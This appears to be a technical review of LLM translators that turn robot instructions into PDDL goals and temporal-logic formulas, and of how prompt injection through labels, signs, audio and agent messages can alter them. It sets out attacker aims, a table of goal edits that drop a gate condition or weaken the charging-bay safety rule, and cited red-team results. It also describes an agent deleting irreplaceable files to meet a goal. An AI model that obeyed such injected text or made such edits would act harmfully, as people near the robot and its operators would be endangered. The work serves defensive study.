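# Adversarial text in the translation of instructions into PDDL goals and temporal-logic specifications

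## How does an instruction become a formal goal?

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading from a known situation to a desired one. Planning programs and the related programs that compute robot controllers accept only formal input. Planners usually take input in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a task as objects, facts, actions and a goal. Designers of robot controllers often use temporal logic instead, a family of languages for stating what must hold at which times that includes linear temporal logic (LTL) and signal temporal logic (STL).

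Most people who give robots orders cannot write these languages. Large language models usually can, so researchers now place one between the person and the planner as a translator, which turns a plain-language instruction into a PDDL goal or a temporal-logic formula. This arrangement is vulnerable because the robot acts on the translator's output, and some of the text being translated may come from someone who has no authority to direct the robot.

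Suppose a warehouse robot receives this instruction: "Take crate 1 to dock B and leave gate 1 closed. Never enter the charging bay while a person is in it." The crate is at dock A. A short route to dock B runs through the charging bay, and a longer one runs through a corridor behind gate 1. The first sentence describes a situation the robot should bring about. The second sets a rule for the whole journey, which PDDL and temporal logic treat differently from a goal.

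### From instruction to motion

The process begins with a prompt. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) built one for video game testers and print it in full in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. It contains the PDDL domain (the rules of the game world), a list of the available objects with their types, and the tester's goal in plain language. The model must reply with only a goal clause or, if the domain cannot express the goal, a short explanation. An earlier version also included every fact about the starting situation, but the team removed those facts because accuracy fell on the larger files. The starting situation comes directly from the game, so the model writes only the goal.

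Other systems have the model write more of the specification. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) prompts the model for a complete problem file, so the model has to infer the objects, the initial state and the goal from the task description. The prompt may also include few-shot examples, which pair descriptions with finished files from the same domain. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 works of this general kind, including some in which the model also writes the domain. A change in the text can affect any part of the specification that the model writes.

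A robot's translator usually needs a description of the scene too. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) the instruction, the current observation and a record of the robot's actions so far. The model returns one STL formula for the entire task.

Some translators do not generate text. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to answer fixed questions about the instruction, such as whether it names a place that the robot must never enter. An ordinary program then assembles an LTL formula from the answers. Every formula is well-formed, meaning that a parser accepts it and its names and types are valid, but Schön and colleagues point out that it can still have the wrong meaning.

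A solver then computes how the robot can satisfy the formula. For a PDDL goal, the solver is a planner, which searches for a list of actions. For a temporal-logic formula, it is often a controller synthesiser, which uses a mathematical model of the robot to compute a control rule that makes the robot's behaviour satisfy the formula. The robot then executes the result. *PDDL Domain and Problem File Example*, from the documentation of ROS, a common framework for robot software, adds a duration to an action because a real arm takes time to lift a block.

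The system that Torshizi and colleagues built also feeds execution results back to its vision-language model. A motion controller updates ten times a second while a monitor computes how close the robot is to breaking each active clause of the specification. When the robot breaks one, the monitor sends the model the clause, the time and the size of the violation. The model then replans without discarding the original specification, so a mistake in that specification can remain after replanning. Still, on 49 combinations of manipulation tasks and constraints, the system finished 80% safely, against 14% for SmolVLA, which maps instructions and observations directly to actions without a logical specification.

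### Facts, actions and goals in PDDL

A PDDL task consists of two files. The domain file defines what stays the same from task to task: the types of object, the predicates that can describe them, and the actions. The problem file defines a single task's objects, initial state and goal. A fact is a predicate applied to particular objects, such as `(at crate1 dockA)`, and a state is the set of facts true at one moment. The initial state lists only the true facts, and any fact not listed counts as false, as Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains.

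An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Driving between two places in the warehouse could look like this:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?r ?to) (not (at ?r ?from))))
```

The goal is a condition on facts, usually a conjunction. For the first sentence of the instruction it is:

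```
(:goal (and (at crate1 dockB) (closed gate1)))
```

Gate 1 is closed at the start, and the robot has to open it to use the corridor. The planner can find two plans. The one through the charging bay takes four actions: load the crate, drive to the bay, drive to dock B, and unload. The one through the corridor takes six, because the robot must also open the gate and close it afterwards. A planner that looks for the shortest plan returns the route through the bay, whether or not somebody is standing in the bay.

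### Final-state goals and trajectory constraints

Why doesn't the goal rule that out? The answer lies in the definition of a valid plan. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, give it in full. Let I be the initial state and G the goal. A plan a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ is valid if there is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ such that

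- s₀ = I;
- each state sᵢ satisfies the preconditions of aᵢ, and applying aᵢ to it yields sᵢ₊₁;
- sₙ satisfies G.

G appears only in the last condition. The planner checks it against the final state sₙ, and the states in between can be any that the actions allow.

The language's own manual, *PDDL*, has an example that shows the effect, though it serves a different purpose there. A briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck are at home, with the paycheck inside the briefcase. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. This goal allows the paycheck to travel to the office and back, as long as it is home at the end. For gate 1 this is roughly what the user wants, since "leave gate 1 closed" describes the final state. But a goal of this kind can't keep the robot out of the charging bay along the way. If a translator adds `(not (at robot1 bay))` to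 the goal, a robot that drives through the occupied bay and stops at dock B still satisfies it.

A rule about the journey needs another construct. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, proposed one, the trajectory constraint, which applies to the entire sequence of states that a plan visits. Its operators include `always` and `sometime`. The bay rule becomes:

```
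(:constraints
  (always (not (and (at robot1 bay) (at person1 bay)))))
```

Bonassi and colleagues define `always φ` as the requirement that every state from s₀ to sₙ satisfies φ. With `person1` in the bay, this makes the four-action plan invalid at its second step, so the planner has to use the corridor. The constraint can go in the problem file beside the goal. Gerevini and Long also allow it in the domain file, reasoning that some constraints are safety conditions or operating procedures that every plan in the domain must respect.

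The same proposal introduced soft constraints. A `preference` is a condition that a plan may violate in exchange for a penalty, and it always counts as true when checking whether a plan is valid. If a translator wraps the bay rule in a preference, the file looks much as before, but the planner may send the robot through the occupied bay whenever the penalty adds less than the detour to the metric being minimized. If that metric doesn't include the penalty, the rule has no effect.

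Action preconditions can enforce the same rule as the `always` constraint, and Bonassi and colleagues show how to compute them. For each action, their method finds the condition under which the action would produce a forbidden state and adds the negation of that condition to the action's preconditions. Here, a state is forbidden if `(at robot1 bay)` and `(at person1 bay)` are both true. Driving into the bay makes the first fact true and leaves the second unchanged, so the result is forbidden exactly when the person is already there, and the action gains the precondition `(not (at person1 bay))`. Driving out of the bay makes the first fact false, and loading a crate changes neither fact, so these actions need no new precondition. Bonassi and colleagues prove that the rewritten problem has a solution exactly when the original has one. A planner that doesn't support trajectory constraints can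 therefore still enforce the rule, which is now part of the action definitions that a goal-only translator reads but does not write.

Both versions are limited by the assumptions of classical planning, which Balyo and colleagues list: the world is discrete and fully observable, actions have predictable outcomes, and nothing happens except through the planned actions. A person who walks into the bay halfway through the plan breaks the last assumption. If the initial state omits `(at person1 bay)`, the planner treats the bay as empty for the whole plan, and the constraint excludes no plans even though it is correct. In systems where the translator also writes the initial state, the protection depends on the translator including that fact.

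### Linear temporal logic

LTL states conditions on a sequence of moments. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each moment. The crate instruction needs four:

- d: crate 1 is at dock B;
- c: gate 1 is closed;
- p: a person is in the charging bay;
- b: the robot is in the charging bay.

Grounding connects these letters to the world. In Schön and colleagues' account, a labelling function maps each state of the physical system to the set of propositions that hold in it, so a trajectory of the robot becomes a sequence of these sets. The formula constrains that sequence. Swapping the groundings of two propositions changes the robot's task without changing the formula.

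LTL has temporal operators as well as the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). In the examples below, k stands for "a supervisor has given clearance".

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `G φ` | φ holds at every moment | `G c`: gate 1 stays closed throughout |
| `F φ` | φ holds now or at some later moment | `F d`: crate 1 is at dock B at some point |
| `φ U ψ` | ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds at every moment before it | `¬b U k`: the robot stays out of the bay until clearance, and clearance must come |
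| `φ W ψ` | as with U, or else φ holds for ever | `¬b W k`: the robot stays out of the bay until clearance, which may never come |

The crate instruction reads:

`F(d ∧ c) ∧ G(p → ¬b)`

At some moment the crate is at dock B with the gate closed, and at every moment, if a person is in the bay (p), the robot is not in the bay (not b). The second half is the safety clause, the part of a specification that forbids something throughout execution. It is equivalent to the PDDL3 constraint because "not both p and b" and "if p then not b" have the same truth table.

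The formula is a reasonable translation, but it reflects choices the user never made. F(d ∧ c) only requires that the delivery be done and the gate closed at one moment, so the robot could reopen the gate a minute later, whereas the PDDL goal describes the state at the end of the plan. The safety clause is stricter than the user's wording, because the user prohibited *entering* the bay while a person is in it and the clause prohibits *being* there. If a person walks in while the robot is charging, the robot violates the clause even though it obeyed the instruction. A literal version would be `G(¬b → X(p → ¬b))`, where X means "at the next moment", so that a robot outside the bay is not inside with a person one step later. The stricter clause is probably better for a warehouse, but a controller that cannot predict where people walk can guarantee it only by staying out of the bay altogether.

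Translators often handle a sentence's logical structure and its names separately. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the atomic propositions in its training data with numbered placeholders, so that a model could learn sentence patterns without depending on one domain's vocabulary. In that form the bay rule is "never prop_2 while prop_1", which translates to `G(prop_1 → ¬prop_2)`. A second step restores the names. Errors can occur in either the structure or the names. If the second step puts the loading area where the charging bay belongs, the formula is wrong even though its structure is correct.

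### Signal temporal logic

LTL propositions are true or false, and LTL time has no unit. STL uses clock time and measured quantities such as distance or speed. In the version that Torshizi and colleagues use, a basic statement compares a signal with a threshold, and each temporal operator applies over a time window [a, b]. With time in seconds, `F_[0,120] d` means that the crate is at dock B at some point within two minutes. `G_[0,60](v ≤ 0.5)` limits the robot's speed v to half a metre per second for the first minute.

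Let δ be the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person. A rule that keeps the robot at least 1.0 m from people for 300 seconds is

`G_[0,300](δ ≥ 1.0)`

The STL rule differs from the charging-bay rule, G(p → ¬b). If a robot and a person stand 1.5 m apart inside the bay, they satisfy the STL rule but break the charging-bay rule. If the robot passes 0.5 m from somebody in the corridor, it breaks the STL rule but satisfies the charging-bay rule. The STL rule also stops applying after 300 seconds.

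STL also measures how far a robot is from breaking a rule, or how badly it breaks it, with a quantity called robustness. For the statement δ ≥ 1.0, robustness is δ − 1.0. For G, it is the smallest value in the window, so a robot whose closest approach is 1.3 m scores 0.3, and one whose closest approach is 0.8 m scores −0.2. The controller of Torshizi and colleagues optimizes for high robustness as well as for following a planned path and moving smoothly. The threshold and the window therefore affect the robot's motion. Changing 1.0 to 0.1 would let the robot come much closer without breaking the rule, though the clause would still parse and look like a safety rule.

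Torshizi and colleagues prompt their model to write each specification as a conjunction of safety clauses, all under G, and an ordered series of goals, mostly under F. A program then cuts the task into stages and copies every safety clause into each stage. This keeps the rules in force while the robot opens a drawer, picks up a bowl and puts it down, but any clause missing from the first formula will also be missing from every stage.

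### Why a solver pursues a wrong goal faithfully

Whether a plan is valid depends on the initial state, the actions and the goal, not on the user's sentence. Suppose a person is in the bay, the bay constraint is in place, and the translator has dropped `(closed gate1)` from the goal. The planner sends the robot through the corridor and leaves the gate open behind it, because closing it would add an action and contribute nothing to the goal. The plan has five steps instead of six, and it is correct by this definition. A human porter might have shut the gate out of habit, but a planner that minimises the number of actions will never do so unless the specification requires it, and a better planner will leave the gate open more reliably.

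Controller synthesis gives the same kind of guarantee. If the model of the robot is accurate, the controller satisfies the formula by construction, but the formula may still not match the instruction. Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the formula the user intended, meaning that the two permit exactly the same behaviours. A benchmark includes the intended formula for comparison, but in the warehouse only the user knows what was intended.

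Feedback from the planner does not close this gap. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return error messages from a validator and a planner to the translator for up to five rounds, stopping once the planner can solve the specification. In one of their examples, the planner's message exposes a missing link between two locations that makes a delivery impossible. A goal without the gate condition is easier to solve than the right one, and it triggers no message. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) trace what they call false assurance to translations that usually have valid syntax but much less often have the right meaning, so a formal guarantee can rest on the wrong formula.

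### Prompt injection

A translator receives the instruction, the scene description and the examples as one text. Balyo and colleagues' template puts tags around the domain, the objects and the user's goal, which helps a model tell them apart. But the tags are also text, and nothing in how a language model works forces it to follow commands from only one part of a prompt and treat the rest as information.

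Prompt injection is text from an unauthorised source that a language model treats as an instruction. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera reads the labels on crates and the transcript goes into the scene description. Whoever printed a label has no authority over where the robot drives. If a label's wording leads the translator to omit G(p → ¬b) from the formula, the label is a prompt injection, and the robot may drive through an occupied bay.

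Several similar cases fall outside the definition. A translator can drop the same clause by mistake, with no hostile text in the prompt. A supervisor who tells the robot to ignore the gate has the authority to do so, even if the order is unwise. A false label, such as "crate 1" on the wrong crate, gives the translator false information but no instruction; the formula keeps its structure, and the robot moves the wrong object. These cases call for different remedies, but a planner or synthesiser cannot distinguish a clause removed because of hostile text from one omitted by mistake, because it receives the same formula either way.

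## Where can hostile text enter, and what can it achieve?

A printed label is only one way a stranger's words can reach the warehouse robot's translator. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists typed text, writing in camera images, speech transcripts, web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other agents. An attacker can also tamper with stored files before the robot starts work, but that requires a different kind of access. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), for example, the attacker must submit obfuscated planning domains before deployment.

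No published study appears to have injected hostile text into a translator and scored the resulting formulas clause by clause. The closest experiments attacked robots whose language models choose actions or labels directly. Those robots had no formal specification step, so the results show how readily a model follows text from a given source but are weaker evidence of how that text would change a formula.

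### Who controls each part of the prompt

The translator is supposed to obey the operator's message but cannot check that the operator wrote all of it. The operator may have pasted in someone else's text, or an attacker may have altered the message in a task queue.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) compares hostile text in the task instruction with hostile text among a robot's observations. The target was LLaMAR, a system in which language models, here GPT-4o-mini, split a household task into subtasks, choose each robot's next action and judge whether a subtask is finished. A text-matching program then maps each chosen action to a simulator command, with no formal goal in between. The hostile text was meant to make a robot in a simulated kitchen break two objects. When the text was a bare command, the robot attempted 50% of the hostile actions if the command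 was in the task instruction and 20% if it was among the observations, so position had some effect. But for three of the four more elaborate framings, success rates for the two positions differed by at most 10 percentage points. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the small differences are not very informative.

A translator's prompt might not instruct the model to distinguish the user's requirements from text written by someone else. The prompt printed in *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes an LTL translator, tells the model to translate each requirement it receives and to give a fixed reply if the text has nothing to do with LTL requirements. Since this only tests the text's topic, a stranger's sentence would presumably pass if it reads like a requirement.

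Anyone who can put up a sign or speak near the robot controls part of what it sees and hears. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs against vision-language models that choose a drone's landing site, drive a car or search for a vehicle from the air. These models return a label or a driving command, not a formal specification. A program searched for effective wording and colours, since the same word could fail in one colour scheme and succeed in another. On images not used in the search, the signs produced the attacker's chosen answer 71–91% of the time with GPT-4o and 51–67% with the smaller InternVL2.5, though InternVL2.5 gave that answer 15–33% of the time with no sign. Printed signs also worked on a small robotic car in at least 87% of trials. For drone landing on the images used in the search, *CHAI* reports a success rate of 72.8%, while UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading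 text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives 68.1%.

A prompt can mark text as coming from a camera or microphone, but this does not show who wrote or spoke it. The translator also cannot ignore all text on walls, because a genuine "no entry" notice may matter to the task. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) stresses that hostile text can look just like an ordinary safety notice or sticky note.

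Some robots have no separate channel for orders. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) simulated a ROS 2 robot that takes its orders from text on objects, so the legitimate order and the hostile one reach the model in the same message. The model picks from a fixed list of action labels, again with no formal step. Over 100 runs per text, two of the five models never followed the text that openly told them to disregard their order, but always followed both texts that imitated the structure of a prompt. Spoken attacks also worked. In a test on one model, transcription badly garbled one of the hostile texts, and the model still followed it in 29 of 30 runs.

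Sensor summaries are harder for an attacker to alter, because the robot's own software writes them. In another of Dorzhiev's experiments, a program divided the readings of a laser range scanner into eight sectors and wrote a description of each into the system prompt. An attacker with access to the robot's internal network sent fabricated scans, and the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended in all 90 runs. Dorzhiev notes that this attacker could have sent commands directly to the motors. Fabricated scans are stealthier, because the robot's logs then show a sensible response to obstacles. They also bypass Dorzhiev's text filter, which inspects only camera text and speech.

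A fabricated summary, like a false label on a crate, is false information rather than prompt injection, but an attacker can use it for the same purposes. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) starts from the attacker's goal and rewrites it as false facts about objects or the task's stage, in the format that the robot's software expects. A translator that reads only the summary cannot tell these from true facts. It would need a second source, such as another sensor.

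Messages from other agents can pass on hostile text that those agents have read. When Nagaraja and colleagues put hostile text only in the first robot's observations, the second robot took at least one hostile action in all five runs. When they put it only in the second robot's observations, the first robot took no hostile actions. They attribute this to the order of the prompt, saying that the model chooses the first robot's action before it processes the hostile text. That can't be right as stated, because a single call processes the whole prompt before producing any output. Still, the order of the robots seems to matter. In teams of three, hostile text given to the first robot affected each of the others in 60% of runs, while text given to the last robot affected neither of the others.

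Giving each robot its own model call cut the second robot's rate from 60% to zero in a repeat of the two-robot test. But the robots still shared a memory, and a text that presented the hostile action as part of the second robot's job succeeded in one of five runs. A translator that reads a teammate's notes has the same problem, because the notes arrive as ordinary text from a trusted source.

### Four aims

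The correct formula for the warehouse instruction was `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G(p → ¬b)`: deliver the crate with the gate closed, and never be in the charging bay with a person. Let e stand for "crate 2 is at the exit", n for "it is night" and m for "the robot is moving". An attacker could want any of these changes:

| Aim | Change to the formula | Effect in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Add an unwanted task | `F e` joins the conjunction | The robot also takes crate 2 to the exit |
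| Remove a wanted task | `F(d ∧ c)` becomes `F d` | The robot may leave gate 1 open |
| Weaken a safety clause | `G(p → ¬b)` becomes `G((p ∧ n) → ¬b)` | By day, the robot may drive through an occupied bay |
| Make the task impossible | `G ¬m` joins the conjunction | No plan delivers the crate, so the robot stays where it is |

Removing a task or weakening a safety clause weakens the whole formula, which then permits every behaviour it did before and some new ones. The robot may therefore still behave correctly for weeks, if the correct behaviour also happens to be the most efficient. The other two changes rule behaviours out, and their effects show as soon as the robot acts or fails to act.

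*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists "unsafe goal generation" and "safety constraint bypass" among the threats to robot planning. These roughly match the first and third aims. The experiments provide much more evidence about added and abandoned tasks than about weakened safety rules. In 55% of 80 single-robot runs by Nagaraja and colleagues, the robot carried out at least part of the hostile goal and failed its own task. In another 12.5%, it carried out at least part of the hostile goal and completed its own task, so a supervisor who checked only the assigned task would have noticed nothing. In another 25%, it did neither. This happened in nine of the ten runs where the hostile text falsely reported that the destination was out of order, and no item was delivered in those nine.

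None of the attacked systems had a written safety clause, so these rates don't estimate how often hostile text would remove or narrow one. The nearest case is the drone-landing test, where a sign led the model to pick a crowded roof as the safe one. In a temporal-logic system, that would be a grounding error, because the formula could still require a safe landing site while "safe" referred to the wrong roof.

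### Halting a robot with false warnings

Making a robot stop takes the least effort of the four. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added short phrases that sound like safety warnings to the audio transcript of a simulated home robot. They tested four vision-language models, which choose one of 25 actions and return it as structured data. This output isn't a formal specification, because it states no goal and no rule for the rest of the task. When the six most effective phrases were used one at a time, the robot halted in 38–74% of trials, depending on the model. Three different phrases together raised this to 79–98%, while one phrase repeated three times gave 29–80%.

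Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, as a safety engineer would, even though they all come from one attacker. Warnings were also more effective when they could not be checked against the camera image. A reported fault inside a motor stopped the robot more often than a reported spill on the floor (10.9% against 2.4%, across all models and defences).

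Telling the models to distrust audio lowered the average rate at which they stopped completely in response to the five strongest phrases from 68% to 12%. But all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen3-VL mostly acknowledged the warning instead of stopping, and it failed to advance its task in 98% of trials, 31.5 percentage points above its rate without an attack.

Sending the operator's orders through a separate channel may work better than relying on wording. The rate of full stops was 2–4% when the orders came as plain text and only background speech came through the audio transcript, compared with 5–14% when both came through audio. The paper's table of set-ups describes the comparison this way, but elsewhere the paper describes it as putting the warning itself into the operator's text, which would make it weaker evidence for separate channels.

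If the system writes its formula before the robot moves, a warning shouted halfway through the job reaches the translator only if the system translates again. For the same reason, a real emergency stop can't depend on the translator, and Steinberg and Gal recommend hardware interlocks or a separate safety classifier.

### A hostile operator and a deceived one

A user who asks a robot to do harm and a stranger who deceives an honest user's robot may be trying to produce the same formula. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a benchmark of 36 tasks for coding agents that control a robot arm, scores the two cases separately. In one, the user asks the arm to paint a prohibited image, and in the other, hostile instructions reach the agent through material it encounters during the task, such as an email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points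 out that the stranger doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent, only a place to leave text that the agent will read.

Keeping the operator's words separate from all other text, and letting only the operator's words create or change clauses, helps against the stranger. The Santa Cruz group plans to work on authenticating the instructions a robot reads and checking them against its mission. Showing the operator the finished formula in plain language may also help, because an honest operator wants to find the error.

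None of this stops a hostile operator, because the message is authentic, the translation may be accurate, and the attacker is the one reviewing it. Stopping a hostile operator requires a limit on what any operator may order, such as a rule about the charging bay that no instruction can alter. An honest operator who pastes in a stranger's text falls between the two cases, because authentication succeeds even though someone else wrote part of the message.

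Attackers also differ in what they know. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, call an attack black-box when the attacker has no inside knowledge of the system and can only send it text or speech. Nagaraja and colleagues assume such an attacker. Burbano and colleagues use the term more loosely, for an attacker who cannot see inside the model but knows its system prompt. The looser assumption seems right for translators, since Balyo and colleagues and *LTLGuard* print their system prompts in full.

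### What a formal step would change

A translator would probably be open to the same routes, because it is the same kind of model reading the same mixture of text, but the success rates may not carry over. LLaMAR's model read the robot's observations at up to 30 steps per task, and each step was another chance for the hostile text to work. The STL system of Torshizi and colleagues writes one formula for the whole task, so a sign has to be in view when the model writes the formula or replans. But a successful attack on a formula lasts longer. Under one of the framings, LLaMAR's robots always went back to their assigned work after the hostile action, while a clause left out of a formula stays missing until something prompts a correction.

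A planner might also make complicated attacks easier. Huang and colleagues note that an attack on a robot has to produce commands the robot can execute, and this requirement seems to have limited the attacks on LLaMAR. Attacks that placed text among the observations, averaged over three framings, succeeded 63% of the time when the goal was to break two objects and 15% when the goal took four dependent steps. With a translator, the attacker would only have to get the final condition into the goal, and the planner would find and order the steps.

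However, an attacker can ask only for what the domain's predicates can express and its actions can bring about. If the domain has no action that breaks a mug, for example, no goal can get one broken. In a warehouse, the attacker's options still include opening gates, moving crates and driving into the charging bay.

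## How can added text change a PDDL goal?

An attacker who can name only gates, crates and places still has several ways to change the crate goal. A small planning model shows what the robot would do after each change. The robot has five actions:

| Action | Requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `load` | The robot is empty and in the same place as the crate | The robot holds the crate |
| `unload` | The robot holds the crate | The crate is where the robot is |
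| `move` | A link leads from the robot's place to the next one | The robot is in the next place |
| `open` | The robot is beside a closed gate | The gate is open and the link through it exists |
| `close` | The robot is beside an open gate | The gate is closed and the link is gone |

Links lead from dock A to the charging bay and from the bay to dock B. The corridor also leads to dock B, with gate 1 between the corridor and dock A. Gate 2 separates dock B from the exit. At the start both gates are closed, the robot and crate 1 are at dock A, crate 2 is at dock B, and a person is in the bay. The problem file contains the `always` rule about the bay, so the robot has to use the corridor. For the correct goal, `(and (at crate1 dockB) (closed gate1))`, the shortest plan has six steps:

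1. Load crate 1.
2. Open gate 1.
3. Move to the corridor.
4. Close gate 1.
5. Move to dock B.
6. Unload crate 1.

### Seven edits and their plans

The plans below follow from the action definitions, assuming the planner returns a shortest plan. They show what each edit would do, but don't measure how often hostile text would produce that edit.

| Edit | Changed part | Plan with a person in the bay | Steps if the bay is empty |
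|---|---|---|---|
| None | `(and (at crate1 dockB) (closed gate1))` | The six steps above | 4 |
| Conjunct added | `(and (at crate1 dockB) (closed gate1) (at crate2 exit))` | 10 steps; crate 2 goes to the exit | 8 |
| Conjunct deleted | `(at crate1 dockB)` | 5 steps; gate 1 stays open | 4 |
| Object swapped | `(and (at crate1 dockB) (closed gate2))` | 5 steps; gate 1 stays open | 4 |
| Fact negated | `(and (at crate1 dockB) (not (closed gate1)))` | 5 steps; gate 1 stays open | 5 |
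| "And" turned into "or" | `(or (at crate1 dockB) (closed gate1))` | 0 steps; the robot stays put | 0 |
| Constraint turned into a preference | `(preference bayrule (always …))` | 4 steps through the occupied bay, if the penalty is low | 4 |
| False fact in the initial state | `(connected dockA corridor)` | 4 steps, with the robot driving at a closed gate | 4 |

Deleting `(closed gate1)` removes only step 4. Somebody watching the robot would see it load the crate, open the gate, drive to dock B and deliver, which would look like normal operation. If the bay is empty, the correct goal and the shortened one give the same four-step plan, so a test run under those conditions wouldn't reveal the edit. The shortened goal may not look suspicious either, because users sometimes leave conditions out themselves. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) points out that they may do so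 because they expect the planner to read the goal with common sense, so a reviewer could take the missing gate condition for the user's own omission.

Replacing gate 1 with gate 2 in the goal produces the same five steps. Gate 2 is already closed and the plan doesn't use it, so the new condition adds no steps, and the goal still has two conjuncts with the expected predicates. Negating the condition on gate 1 also gives five steps, but it is worse than deleting the condition because the goal then requires gate 1 to be open instead of just allowing it. The robot will open gate 1 even when it could go through the bay.

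Turning "and" into "or" is easy to notice here, because gate 1 is closed at the start and the robot has nothing left to do. If both conditions were false at the start, the planner would achieve only the easier one. A domain can rule out this edit by not declaring support for disjunctive goals. Linköping University explains that the declaration lets a parser reject undeclared features, but another of its guides, *Planning Domains and Problem Instances in PDDL*, warns that many planners' parsers ignore it. The warehouse domain can do without `or`, but it needs `not` for the bay rule, even when that rule is an action precondition. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) permit both negation and disjunction in all 23 of their benchmark domains.

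The preference edit doesn't change the goal clause. If each action adds 1 to the plan's total and breaking the bay rule adds w, the bay route totals 4 + w and the corridor route totals 6, so the robot drives through the occupied bay whenever w is below 2. Under Gerevini and Long's definition, a broken `always` preference counts once, however many states break it, so a robot that crossed the occupied bay ten times in one plan would get the same penalty as one that crossed it once. With the same wrapper around `(closed gate1)`, the robot leaves the gate open whenever w is below 1. Green and Dolejsi rate planner support for preferences as medium in their online guide to PDDL, so not every planner could run the edited file.

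A false fact in the initial state can make a plan wrong without mentioning the goal. With `(connected dockA corridor)` in the file, the planner finds a four-step plan that never opens gate 1, and the robot drives up to a closed gate. Adding `(at crate1 dockB)` instead would give an empty plan, because the delivery would already count as done. Leaving out a true fact can also make a plan wrong. Without `(at person1 bay)`, the planner treats the bay as empty.

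Repair loops may make invented facts more likely. Jiang and colleagues' loop stops once the planner finds a plan, so it would stop even if the plan relied on an invented link between two places.

Editing an action definition could do more than any of these changes. For instance, it could let `move` pass through closed gates. But a translator that writes only the goal cannot edit action definitions.

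### Actions the goal never names

To achieve the added conjunct `(at crate2 exit)`, the robot has to take four more steps after delivering crate 1: load crate 2, open gate 2, move to the exit and unload. The goal doesn't require gate 2 to be closed afterwards, so the planner leaves it open. A reviewer who read the goal would find no mention of gate 2, although an open exit may be a more serious problem for the warehouse than a misplaced crate.

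By design, the user states the result and the planner chooses the means, including any action that the domain allows and the goal doesn't rule out. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%, with no mention of deleting files. The agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. An attacker can exploit this freedom to choose the means by asking for a harmless-looking result that the robot can reach only through a harmful action. The attacker doesn't have to describe that action, so a filter that searches the text for dangerous commands may find nothing.

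Weld and Etzioni propose two kinds of standing constraint against such damage. A `restore` constraint on closed gates requires every gate that was closed at the start to be closed again at the end, unless the goal contradicts it. This would put the missing step back after the deletion or the swap, and would make the robot shut gate 2 behind it. It would not help against the negated goal, because the goal takes precedence. A `dont-disturb` constraint overrides the goal. Applying it to gate 2 would leave no valid plan for taking crate 2 out, and crate 1 would stay at dock A as well because the goal is a conjunction. Applying it to gate 1 would also block the legitimate delivery through the corridor, because it forbids opening the gate even for a moment.

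*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that the goal did not prescribe. One of its proposals is to look for the plan with the fewest side effects. After the deletion, that plan would close gate 1 again, but it would also take eight steps and end with the robot back at dock A, because the robot's own position counts as part of the state. The method also doesn't treat an added task as a side effect, because once `(at crate2 exit)` is in the goal, the goal prescribes moving crate 2.

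### Which sentences state goals?

Before formalising a text, a translator has to decide which sentences state goals, which describe the scene, and which to leave out of the file. The model in *LLM+P* (2023) receives one prompt that describes both the initial state and the goal, and has to write both in PDDL. "Leave gate 1 closed" could belong to either, because it implies that the gate is closed now and requires it to be closed later. If the model treats the sentence as description only, `(closed gate1)` appears in the initial state but not in the goal, so the plan no longer has to end with the gate closed.

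The grammar of a sentence doesn't reliably show whether it should be translated as a goal. In Balyo and colleagues' benchmark, one goal is an order ("Eliminate bot b1"). Another, for a bartending robot, begins "Shot 1 contains cocktail 2", which reads like a description of the bar, but the correct translation makes it a goal. To handle such requests well, a translator has to turn some plain statements into goals. It could do the same with a statement on a crate label, which would then become a goal for the warehouse robot.

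The translator also has to leave some words out. Balyo and colleagues class "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as translatable, although a final-state goal cannot express "as fast as possible". But they class "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay" as untranslatable because of the deadline, so the translator must refuse the whole request rather than drop the phrase.

Their prompt also tells the model to use as few expressions and predicates as necessary. They added this instruction because models had been writing convoluted goals that were often wrong, and they report that it worked. But it could also lead a model to omit conditions such as `(closed gate1)`. Because the gate is already closed, the model might treat the condition as unnecessary, and hostile text that calls it unnecessary could more easily get it removed. Nobody seems to have tested this.

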